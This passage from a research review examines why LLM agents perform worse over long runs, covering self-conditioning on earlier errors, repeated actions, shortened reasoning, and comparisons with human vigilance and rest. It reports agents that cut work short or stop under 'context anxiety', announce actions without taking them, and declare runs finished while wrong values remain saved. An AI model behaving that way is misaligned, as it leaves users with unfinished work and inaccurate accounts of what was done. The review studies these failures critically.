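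Devoto and colleagues found something similar in newer models. When they let models decide when to summarise their own context and removed an instruction to wait until it was 85 percent full, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro summarised much earlier. With limits of 128,000 tokens or more, both scored about 8 points lower than when the harness did the summarising. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 showed no comparable loss. The difference is only about seven questions out of 90, and the harness also chose different text to summarise, so this modestly supports the idea that the missing information hurt performance in Mittal's experiment.

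A bigger problem is that none of Mittal's conditions added length while keeping the number of operations the same. In the natural and padded conditions, more operations always meant more text, so a similar decline in both could come from either the extra operations or the extra length. The contexts were probably short, too, since thirty-two simple operations need perhaps a few thousand tokens. The study therefore provides little evidence about an agent with 200,000 tokens of history.

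Some of the results do support Mittal's conclusion. Refchain depends most on finding the right statement among distractors, so performance should have declined most on it if length made the relevant text harder to find. But the strongest models declined least on Refchain. The steepest decline was on Cipher, where one wrong edit makes everything after it wrong. This suggests that dependence between steps mattered more than length in these tasks, but it doesn't show that length is harmless in general.

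The findings may also not apply to newer models. The proprietary models were small and inexpensive, and all nine models are well behind the best of late 2026. The comparison of conditions also left out ToolQA, the only task in which the agent chose its own actions. On ToolQA, success rates fell sharply, but less uniformly than Mittal's summary suggests. Seven models solved every two-step version, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved a fifth of them and the smallest Llama model solved none. With 16 steps, the success rates ranged from zero to 33 percent. All the published rates are close to multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 runs.

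A researcher could separate the effect of the number of operations from the effect of context length with two sets of runs. The first would keep the task at 16 operations and insert 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 tokens of harmless text between them. The second would vary the number of operations and use filler to keep the total length the same. If Mittal is right, success should hardly change across the first set and should depend on the number of operations in the second.

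Mittal also reports that errors became more common during a run. Across the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard. That is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that, in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, the curve for a constant error rate described success better than a straight line or a sudden drop did. Both findings can be true if the constant-rate curve was only the best of three imperfect descriptions.

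Accuracy can fall without a rising hazard, however, because it also counts the steps after the first mistake. Models rarely recovered from a mistake, and the first one tended to come about a third of the way through. Suppose a model has a constant 1 percent chance of making its first mistake at each step of a 30-step task, and every step after that mistake is wrong. Its average accuracy will fall from 95 percent in the first ten steps to 77 percent in the last ten, a larger drop than Mittal found.

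Counting only the steps before each run's first mistake would avoid this problem, but the runs that lasted longest would then tend to come from the best models on the easiest tasks. Another way is to give every model an error-free history and measure its accuracy on the next step, which also ensures that longer contexts don't contain more mistakes.

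## The effect of an agent's own earlier errors

Rahman and colleagues found clusters of mistakes in agents' runs, but these may only mean that some tasks are hard throughout. To test whether one mistake leads to another, a researcher has to keep the task the same and change only the mistakes in the model's context.

An agent's earlier mistakes probably make later ones more likely, because much of a language model's training consists of predicting what comes next in a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain another. Suppose careful writers make a mistake in 1 percent of their lines, careless writers make one in 40 percent, and one writer in 20 is careless. For a reader who has seen none of a writer's work, the chance of a mistake in the next line is about 3 percent. After ten correct lines the chance falls to 1 percent, but if two of the ten were wrong, it rises to 25 percent.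 A model that continued the text according to these odds would make many more mistakes after reading two, an effect called self-conditioning, even though it could still do the work as well as before.

### Rewriting the history of a running sum

The main evidence comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 88 after the first word and 57 after the second. The model was given all the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the words), so it only had to carry out the steps. It had to give each total without writing out any reasoning.

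All but the two smallest of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. A constant error rate of about 4.5 percent per turn would produce the same result, so the researchers also scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Mittal's step accuracy fell partly because one mistake made later answers wrong too. Accuracy per turn avoids this problem, and it still declined.

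To find out why accuracy falls over long runs, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, probably because of the longer context. The largest models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in the largest models. The researchers suggest that larger models remain prone to this self-conditioning because they are better at continuing whatever pattern their context contains.

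This is strong evidence that errors in the context can cause more errors, because the histories differed in little except whether the answers were right. It is weaker evidence about how much self-conditioning matters in practice, because the task is artificial, nothing alerted the models to a mistake, and real histories rarely contain as many errors as the most error-filled ones in the experiment.

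Gemma3 12B also kept going for longer when the researchers let it see only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. But removing earlier turns also shortens the context, so this result alone can't show that the model's errors caused the decline.

### Models that reason before answering

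Thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, did not show self-conditioning in this experiment. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Gemma3 models still got worse as the errors in their history increased, even when they wrote out their steps.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Training that rewards correct answers may make a model less inclined to continue a pattern, and the harness removes a thinking model's old reasoning from the context, so each turn starts without it. They observed that the models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring, because the study would count it as a wrong update if a model ignored a wrong total and worked out the true one. If the models did add up the whole list again, they had a way to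 avoid their earlier errors that an agent often lacks, since it can't redo 100 steps of real work at every turn.

Later work found that thinking models are also affected by earlier errors. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows simple averages over four sets of contest mathematics problems, 60 problems in all.

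| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

The extra length can't easily explain these drops, because correct solutions in the context generally improved performance. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tests. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' answers were also closer in structure to the wrong solution when it was in the context than when it was not. They seem to have reused parts of a solution that they had been told was wrong.

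Qwen3 was robust in one study and not in the other, probably because the histories were so different. A wrong solution contains a plausible argument that a model can borrow, which a bare wrong total does not. An agent's context is usually more like a wrong solution, since it includes plans and explanations as well as results. However, Cheng and colleagues took the wrong solutions from three selected models for each task, so most models were shown another model's errors. They also tested single problems rather than long runs. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate with each round of revising its own answers, but more accurate when a majority vote was taken among independent attempts.

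The effect is small for the strongest models in the table. A loss of two or three points on one problem could still add up over hundreds of steps, but nobody has shown that it does.

Models may also repeat the specific mistake they have read. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open models answered multiple-choice science questions wrongly, more than 75 percent of their wrong choices matched a wrong answer already in the context. Each question had three wrong options, one of which was in the context, so about a third of wrong choices would match by chance.

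### Wrong turns in conversation

Conversations offer a different kind of evidence, since the earlier answers are usually the model's own. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed them one turn at a time. Across 15 models, scores averaged 39 percent lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Scores fell about as much for the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 as for the others. The splitting itself did little harm, since models given all the pieces in one message scored 95 percent as high as with the original wording.

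The models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it. But they also had to respond before they had all the facts, so the 39 percent drop does not measure self-conditioning. A variation in which the user listed every piece of information again in a final message comes closer. GPT-4o scored 76.6 out of 100 in this variation, compared with 90.9 when it received the same list with no earlier conversation. The final message contained everything it needed in both cases, so something in the earlier conversation must have caused the 14-point difference.

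*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. This could well explain the early guesses, but it explains less convincingly why GPT-4o still did worse after the user had restated everything.

To test the influence of earlier replies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 conversations of this kind, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required calls to software functions but fell by 0.13 on programming tasks. In a smaller sample, repeating the word until each reply was as long as the original did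 not change the average gain, so the benefit did not come from a shorter context.

The small average combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong result, removing earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. This method removes useful work along with mistakes. Rewriting the running sums changed only whether the earlier answers were right, so it is the better test of self-conditioning.

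A model's earlier reply can also cause errors later even if it was correct. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using one method of plotting data and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that suited the first method but caused a bug in the second. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

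### Errors left in files and databases

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs. They judged that something similar occurred in roughly 48 percent of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), 33 percent on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 20 percent on GAIA (questions that require tools such as web search). These are rough estimates, not results from controlled tests. The researchers searched for notes about agents repeating earlier mistakes, which agents can do for reasons other than self-conditioning.

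An agent's earlier mistake can cause later errors by corrupting the state of the task. If an agent enters the wrong exchange rate in a spreadsheet at step 30, the prices it later calculates from that rate will be wrong even if it carries out every later step correctly. Another copy of the model, starting with an empty context and the same spreadsheet, would get the same wrong prices. A new context removes self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors because its context contains earlier ones, but it does not correct the spreadsheet.

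An agent's errors can accumulate without any rise in its error rate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes a test of 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even the leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had corrupted an average of 25 percent of a document's content after 20 interactions. A constant rate of damage, at 1.4 percent of the remaining intact content per interaction, would produce the same total.

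In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied the record of a mistake separately from its consequences. They stopped runs at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. In some runs they edited the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the right value, although the wrong one was still saved.

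Editing the history so that it showed the wrong entry as correct lowered the share of the next few entries that ended up right from 50 to 44 percent, which suggests that reading the mistake was not the main problem. The wrong entry was usually one of those next few entries, and the model had little reason to fix it when the history showed it as correct. When the researchers left the mistake in the history and added a note that identified it and gave the right value, the share rose to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for an uninformative note of the same length.

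A second experiment changed the message an agent received after trying to update a database. When the update had not happened, a message reporting success lowered the task completion rate to 28 percent, from 45 percent with a message reporting failure. When the update had happened, the success message raised the rate from 38 to 49 percent.

These results don't rule out self-conditioning, since a single mistake in a long history might have little effect on a model's accuracy. They show that a visible mistake can be useful information. The agents in the first experiment also produced such mismatches without any editing. In 393 of the 1,074 source runs that an agent declared finished, the plan contained a wrong value that the agent's tool had confirmed as saved.

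### Repeating actions that were not mistakes

Agents may also imitate their earlier actions even when those actions were right at the time. Walking north, for example, might lead out of one town but into a wall in the next. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that played the video game *Pokémon Blue*. When its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The report calls this observation anecdotal, and the agent still finished the game twice, first in 813 hours and then in 406.5.

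Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied this tendency in eight simulated environments. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, scored 54.4 on average with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. GPT-4o-mini improved only from 64.6 to 66.0, and on some tasks it did better with the full history. As the context grew, attention to the model's own earlier replies increased, while attention to the environment's messages stayed fairly steady. Much of the attention to earlier replies went to words at about the same position in the reply as the word being written, as if the old reply were a template. This attention pattern suggests that the model was imitating its earlier replies. The scores alone would not show this, because hiding old rounds also shortens the context, which could itself improve performance.

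An agent's tendency to imitate its earlier actions can be strong even when the context clearly marks them as failures. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models on tool calls and program repair. When the context included a failed attempt and its error message, the probability of choosing that attempt again from four options rose from 6 to 54 percent. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the text of the attempt accounted for 83 percent of the overall effect. So the models were mostly copying what they had written, not misreading the error. The largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most working agents.

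Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the context that had produced the failure. *DeLoop* (2026) reports a similar effect in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. The model repeated an action and got the same result at least once in 29.0 percent of tasks when it had its full history, and in 57.3 percent when the harness summarised the history. An agent that repeats itself may therefore be imitating its earlier actions, or it may have no record of them.

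### Practice and mistakes in people

Sinha and colleagues contrast self-conditioning with human performance, which they say typically improves with practice. They cite no evidence for this and tested no people. People do improve at many skills with practice. Well-rested people got better at arithmetic in the 14-day sleep experiment, and specialists got faster within a batch of mammograms. But Adams's participants slowed down within sessions despite days of practice. The contrast is therefore well supported for learning a skill, but much less so for keeping up a dull, familiar task like the running sum.

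Models can also benefit from earlier work if it is correct, as they did when Cheng and colleagues gave them correct solutions. The more relevant difference may be in how people and models respond to mistakes. People often slow down after an error they notice, which psychologists call post-error slowing. But a slower response isn't always more accurate, and someone who hasn't noticed the error has no reason to slow down. The models in the running-sum task got no feedback, and a person adding 100 numbers without feedback might be just as unaware of their errors. It is only an assumption that slowing down would protect people from further errors on such a task.

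People also find it hard to disregard information they know to be wrong. Cheng and colleagues compare their results to anchoring, in which a discredited number or idea continues to influence people's judgements. The behaviour is similar, though the causes may differ, so models are probably not the only ones misled by errors they have already rejected.

To compare people with models directly, researchers could ask people to continue a half-finished running sum from a written log, and vary how many of the earlier totals are wrong. The participants would have only the log, as a model has only its context, whereas people who had done the first half themselves might remember doing it. If participants made more errors when the log contained more errors, self-conditioning would have a human counterpart.

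## Agent behaviour that resembles tiredness or boredom

Agents on long runs sometimes hurry, stop before the task is finished, check their work less, or give tiredness as a reason for quitting. This behaviour looks more like human fatigue than an arithmetic error does. Researchers and developers have given it names such as "cognitive fatigue" and "context anxiety", but they usually measured something narrower than the names suggest.

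### The Fatigue Index

*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* introduces a score between 0 and 1, the Fatigue Index, which a program recalculates each time a model writes a token. The index combines three signals. Attention to the prompt is the share of the model's attention, in its last layer, that goes to the original instructions. Drift is the distance between the model's current internal state (the numbers its last layer produces for the latest token) and its state at the end of the prompt. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. It is low when the model is almost certain of the next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The formula is

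*FI* = 0.40(1 − *A*) + 0.25*D* + 0.35*E*,

where *A* is the attention share, *D* is the drift, and *E* is how far the entropy lies outside a range that the researchers consider healthy. *D* and *E* are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

The researchers studied nine open models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, but ran most of their tests on OPT-2.7B. That model generated 27,405 answers of at most 120 tokens, about a paragraph each. Between 40 and 47 percent of the tokens repeated phrases it had already generated. Over whole answers, the index had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.86 with repetition, depending on the set of questions. Over the first 20 tokens, the correlation was only about 0.4, so the index is better at detecting repetition than at predicting it.

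On one set of questions, the index was higher for a highly repetitive answer than for a less repetitive one about 98 percent of the time. Using entropy alone gave the correct ranking 95 percent of the time. These results are partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because repetitive text is easy to predict and therefore has low entropy. Attention to the prompt has the largest weight in the formula, but using it alone gave the correct ranking only 31 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

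The index can also rise when nothing is wrong. As an answer grows, the prompt's share of attention tends to shrink, and the model's internal state drifts from where it started. Suppose attention to the prompt falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and drift rises from 0.2 to 0.6, while entropy stays in the healthy range. The index then rises from 0.21 to 0.51, just past the researchers' alarm threshold of 0.50, even if the text is good. In their tests, the index rose most sharply within the first five tokens, whereas tiredness develops gradually.

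A rising index also does not show that the model is using up a resource. All three signals depend only on the model's weights and the text so far, so a fresh copy given the same text would produce the same readings. The researchers do not claim to have found such a resource, and they call the name "an intentional analogy". Their index detects repetition well in small models, but they did not test it on agents that use tools.

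### Hurrying near the context limit

Developers use the term "context anxiety" for an agent's tendency to wrap up early when it believes it is nearing the limit of its context window. Cognition described this in September 2025 after rebuilding its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room. Its estimates of how many tokens remained were very precise but consistently too low.

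Cognition's fix is the best evidence about the cause. It switched to a version of the model with a million-token context window but let the agent use only 200,000 tokens, and the shortcuts stopped. If context length or the amount of work already done had caused the hurry, raising the apparent limit should not have helped. The behaviour therefore resembles hurrying before a deadline more than tiredness. However, Nolan gives no figures for how often the model took shortcuts before or after the change, and switching versions may have changed something else.

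Even with this habit, the new model raised Devin's scores on complete tasks by 12 percent in Cognition's own tests, according to Marcu (2025) in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*.

Anthropic saw the same habit in Sonnet 4.5 during long coding runs. Compaction makes the context much shorter but did not stop the habit, which is another reason to doubt that length itself was responsible. Anthropic's engineers next tried Opus 4.5 in the same harness. They wrote in one account that it "largely removed" the habit, while Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the habit was gone.

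The behaviour has since reappeared, but only occasionally. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, this 2026 model sometimes suggests a new session, offers to hand over its work, or cuts the work short when a session gets very long. This happens most often when the harness shows a countdown of remaining tokens, so Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown or tell the model that it has plenty of room. Late in a long session, Fable 5 may also announce its next action and then stop without taking it. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story written to promote the model, describes Cognition leaving it to work overnight, which suggests that these cases are rare enough to make that practical.

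### Quitting because of tiredness

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, representing minutes, an agent could eat its marshmallow and end the run or keep waiting. The researchers ran this test 84,540 times with models from eight families. In many runs, they told the agent to play a child, an adult or an older person, and how much it liked marshmallows. Some agents waited alone, while others could see what their companions did.

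Agents ate the marshmallow early in about one run in six. The researchers had another model sort the agents' stated reasons into seven categories, and checked 200 of the labels themselves. Among agents that quit in the first six steps, 43 percent gave impulse or craving as the reason. Among those that quit in the last six, 16 percent gave that reason, 42 percent cited costs and benefits, and 20 percent cited fatigue, a category that included boredom. Words about duration, such as "already" and "waited", became two and a half times as common.

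These results show how agents explained quitting, but they provide little evidence about whether waiting made them quit. Overall, the risk of quitting was highest at the first step and low afterwards, though it rose again later for two of the models. The agents also had no demanding work to do. At each step, they received a message with the number of minutes elapsed, so they had far more reason to mention a long wait at minute 17 than at minute 1.

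At any given step, the odds of quitting were 8.7 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult, and 5.6 times as high for one playing an older person. When the researchers removed the roles and the cravings, nearly every agent waited to the end. An agent told to play a child who craves marshmallows may eat one only because the role calls for it.

The agents' talk of costs and benefits also doesn't convincingly describe a real calculation. The rules don't penalize waiting, and the remaining wait gets shorter with each step. An agent at minute 17 has to wait only three more minutes for the second marshmallow, so quitting should look worse than it did at the start.

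### Shorter reasoning in longer contexts

The clearest measurements of reduced effort come from *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026). They gave five reasoning models the same problems under different conditions and counted the tokens each model wrote while reasoning. In one condition, a long passage from Shakespeare's plays came before the problem. In another, the model solved two unrelated problems in one reply. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens per problem on 400 olympiad-level maths problems, with accuracy in brackets.

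| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | Two problems together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 (74.5%) | 16,415 (67.8%) | 20,165 (62.4%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 (72.7%) | 6,252 (67.0%) | 5,635 (52.8%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 (73.8%) | 11,876 (64.0%) | 17,408 (64.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23,090 (82.8%) | 19,879 (80.3%) | 13,653 (67.0%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 (74.8%) | 23,380 (70.8%) | 19,630 (65.0%) |

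Gemini 3 Flash showed the largest reduction, writing 74 percent less when it answered a science question after an unrelated one in the same conversation. Its accuracy hardly changed. Kimi K2, however, wrote slightly more than usual when a maths problem followed an earlier one.

Most of the missing reasoning was checking done after the model had reached a possible answer. On an easier set of maths problems, Qwen3-32B used 12 percent fewer tokens to reach its first possible answer when the Shakespeare was present, and 36 percent fewer after that. The researchers then cut the last 64 tokens from reasoning that was almost finished and had the model write the next 64 again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21 percent of the time without the Shakespeare, and 46 percent of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front of the same reasoning. It also wrote "wait" about half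 as often with the Shakespeare.

The model also reported more confidence in the same reasoning when the Shakespeare came before it. The researchers asked it to rate partial solutions it had written without any extra text, and it gave the highest rating to 62 percent of them. When they put the Shakespeare in front of the same solutions, the share rose to 90 percent.

In the Shakespeare condition, these models cut their reasoning short on the first problem they saw. They had done no earlier work, so the cause must be the text they had read, whereas a person who stopped checking answers late in the day might well be tired. Rodionov and colleagues did not test agents, but an agent's context contains plenty of text that is irrelevant to the current step. If the effect carries over, agents will check less as their contexts grow. This will do the most harm on difficult steps, since the models lost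 accuracy mainly on medium and hard problems.

### Imitation, habit or a trade-off

Models may behave in all these ways because they imitate how people write about long work. Training text includes many accounts of people getting bored, giving up, or rushing to finish. A model that reads that 17 minutes have passed may continue in the same way. This fits the marshmallow experiment well, because the agents' reasons changed with the roles they played. Bogdanov and colleagues also think the shift in wording most likely comes from learned human language, though they leave open how much the structure of the task contributed. But imitation doesn't explain the shortened reasoning well. A scene from Shakespeare doesn't suggest that anyone has been working for hours, and the Qwen3 reasoning that the researchers read mentioned the passage only briefly, to dismiss it as irrelevant.

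Another explanation is that models keep habits that were useful during training. If an agent gets no reward for a training run that overflows its context window, it can learn to finish early whenever the limit seems near. The developer Tim Kellogg similarly guessed in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025) that Sonnet 4.5's habits came from training it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This is speculation, but a training habit would explain why the behaviour varied so much from one Claude model to the next.

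Rodionov and colleagues tested a small open model, Olmo 3, after successive stages of training. Irrelevant text shortened its reasoning by 29 percent after the stage in which it learned to copy worked examples, and by 22 percent after the final stage. Training that rewards short or low-compute answers could shorten reasoning, but later rewards did not create the effect in this model, since it was already present. The worked examples could, however, have come from models that already had it. A simpler possibility is that the examples rarely included long irrelevant passages, so the model never learned to reason at full length after one.

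The researchers tested this by training the model further on examples with irrelevant text added. After that training, a long passage shortened the model's reasoning by only 2 percent, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1 to 93.8 percent. So training can largely prevent the shorter reasoning, but shorter reasoning accounts for only part of the lost accuracy.

Models might also learn to trade effort against reward, putting in less effort when more seems unlikely to increase the reward. This would be functionally similar to the opportunity-cost account of human vigilance, in which people can still do the task but find it less worthwhile than the alternatives. To establish the similarity, researchers would have to show that a model's effort falls during a run while its ability stays intact, that a larger reward restores the effort, and that a better alternative reduces it.

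The existing evidence gives this explanation little support. When Rodionov and colleagues told Gemma to check everything again, its accuracy rose only from 67.0 to 68.3 percent with the Shakespeare passage still in the context. When they also removed the passage, it rose to 71.8 percent. The irrelevant text therefore made checking less effective as well as less frequent. Asking gpt-oss-120b for maximum effort made it reason for about 14 percent longer with or without the passage, so the passage still cut its reasoning in half. But these experiments told the models to try harder without varying the reward for a correct answer.

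Context anxiety is a better candidate for a trade-off, because the agent's effort changed with its apparent budget, but saving a scarce budget is different from finding a more rewarding activity. The closest these studies come to a competing activity is the second problem in Rodionov and colleagues' paired condition, where models used 28 to 41 percent fewer tokens per problem. The models may have been dividing their effort between two worthwhile tasks, or they may just tend to keep replies to a certain length. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by changing how many points the second problem is worth. If models trade effort for reward, they should reason less about the first problem when the second is worth more.

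The same method could test for something like boredom. An experimenter could save an agent's state early and late in a dull task, offer copies from both points a more rewarding task, and see how often they switch. The early and late contexts would need to be the same length and not mention waiting or tiredness. Some copies from each point should be offered no other task, only a larger reward for continuing. If late copies switched more often than early ones but worked as well when the reward for continuing was high enough, that would be good evidence that the agent's behaviour functionally resembles what the opportunity-cost account describes. No study described here included such a test.

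## What restores performance in people and in agents

Offering a larger reward is one way to find out why performance has fallen. Other remedies can serve as tests if they change something that matters under one explanation but not another. The usual remedies are rest, interruptions and feedback for people, and resets, summaries and notes for agents.

### Interruptions, feedback and rewards

Mackworth gave some people a half-hour rest and interrupted others with a telephone call. *The vigilance decrement* reports that the rest, the call and feedback on performance could each reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

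The telephone call is hard for the overload account to explain, because answering the phone is not much of a rest. Jenkins's 1958 experiment, in which people watched a clock for double steps and also responded to flashes, raises a similar difficulty. One group had a 30-second interruption every five minutes, and their detection and speed fell much less than those of people who worked without interruptions. If 30 seconds can restore most of what five minutes of watching uses up, the resource must recover nearly ten times as fast as it drains. That is possible, and another 1958 experiment fits gradual recovery. McCormack interrupted a monitoring task after 40 minutes, and people's responses sped up more after a longer interruption.

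Feedback and urging both encourage people to try harder, but only feedback lets them learn about signals they missed. Since urging did not help, the information probably mattered more than the encouragement. This fits the expectancy account. But feedback also breaks the monotony, and an instruction to pay attention may be a weak incentive.

Money is a stronger incentive, but Hemmerich and colleagues note that rewards during a watch help only briefly. This may be because people run low on some mental resource again, or because the money stops seeming worth the effort.

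### Rest or a change of task

Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, proposed that a goal fades when people keep it in mind for too long, much as they stop noticing the feel of their clothes. They argued that this, rather than running out of attention, explains why performance declines. If so, briefly setting the goal aside should refresh it.

The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find* describes an experiment in which 84 people were tested on a repetitive 50-minute task. One group did only the task. Two other groups first memorised four digits and had to respond if one appeared on the screen, but only one of these groups was shown digits, on two occasions. A fourth group saw the same digits and ignored them. Performance held steady in the group that responded to digits and fell in the other three.

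These comparisons show that neither seeing the digits nor remembering them was enough to prevent the decline. Two quick responses also gave people no real rest, so the overload account does not easily explain the benefit. But each group had only about 21 people, which is too few to rule out a small decline.

Two other researchers, Helton and Russell, soon questioned the benefit of such brief switches in a 2012 paper, "Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused". In *Rest is best* (2015), they compared rest with several changes of task. In the larger of two experiments, 521 students watched small ovals that appeared every 1.2 seconds, and pressed a key when one was 25 millimetres from the centre of the screen instead of 20. After three and a half minutes, they rested, continued or switched to another task for just under two minutes, and then all did the oval task again.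 The table shows how their performance changed. Sensitivity is measured by A′, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

| Activity in between | Change in sensitivity (A′) | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Resting, with a countdown on the screen | +0.053 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a rare letter | +0.004 | 25 ms slower |
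| Remembering the positions of dots | −0.011 | 18 ms slower |
| Continuing to watch the ovals | −0.043 | 41 ms slower |

Helton and Russell had used the overload account to predict this order. They expected rest to come first, then remembering letters, which has the least in common with watching the ovals, then the two tasks that have more in common with it, in either order, and continuing last. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders fit, so they calculated that the probability of a match by chance was 0.017. This overstates the evidence, because almost any account would put rest first and continuing last. With those two positions fixed, 2 of the 6 possible orders fit, so chance would produce a match one time in three.

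Relief from monotony does not easily explain why resting worked better than a memory task, since watching a countdown during the rest is hardly more interesting. In the smaller experiment, with 266 students, those who switched to watching for a letter lost about as much sensitivity as those who continued, though their responses slowed only half as much. That result counts against the idea that setting a goal aside is enough.

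Even so, A′ can change when only the response criterion shifts, so rest may not have restored sensitivity. The two studies also used very different tasks. Watching the ovals tired people within minutes, while Ariga and Lleras's task lasted most of an hour. People may benefit more from rest on an intense task and from variety on a dull one.

The benefits of rest may not last. *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* found that people responded faster immediately after a 15-minute rest, but the improvement was no longer significant by the end of the session. The same researchers had earlier found no significant benefit from a five-minute rest. *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of breaks shorter than ten minutes, found that they reduced fatigue but did not significantly improve performance on cognitively demanding tasks. Longer breaks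 helped performance more, which could reflect gradual recovery or gradual relief from boredom.

### Why a pause should not help an agent

Idle time alone should not help an agent with fixed weights, because its context stays the same. A pause can still affect performance if something else changes, such as when the harness adds the current time to the context. In the Claude Code bug, an idle hour caused the software to start deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made the agent worse. An engineer who sees an agent improve after a pause should look for such a change.

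A reset does change the context, but it may remove something that the agent still needs along with the text that was doing harm.

### A million moves in fresh contexts

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took resets to an extreme by using a new context for every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg when needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution in one go usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero on larger puzzles.

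The harness used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. For each move, the harness gave the model only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, and the harness passed both to a fresh call. The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

The researchers tested samples of moves from puzzles of different sizes and found that the error rate stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. Each extra disk doubles the length of the solution but adds very little to the context of any one move. We would therefore expect a stable error rate if errors depend on the model's input and not on how many steps the system has taken.

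The fresh contexts did not eliminate errors, however, and the system relied on voting to correct them. For each move, the harness collected answers from separate calls until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

*P*(right answer wins) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³].

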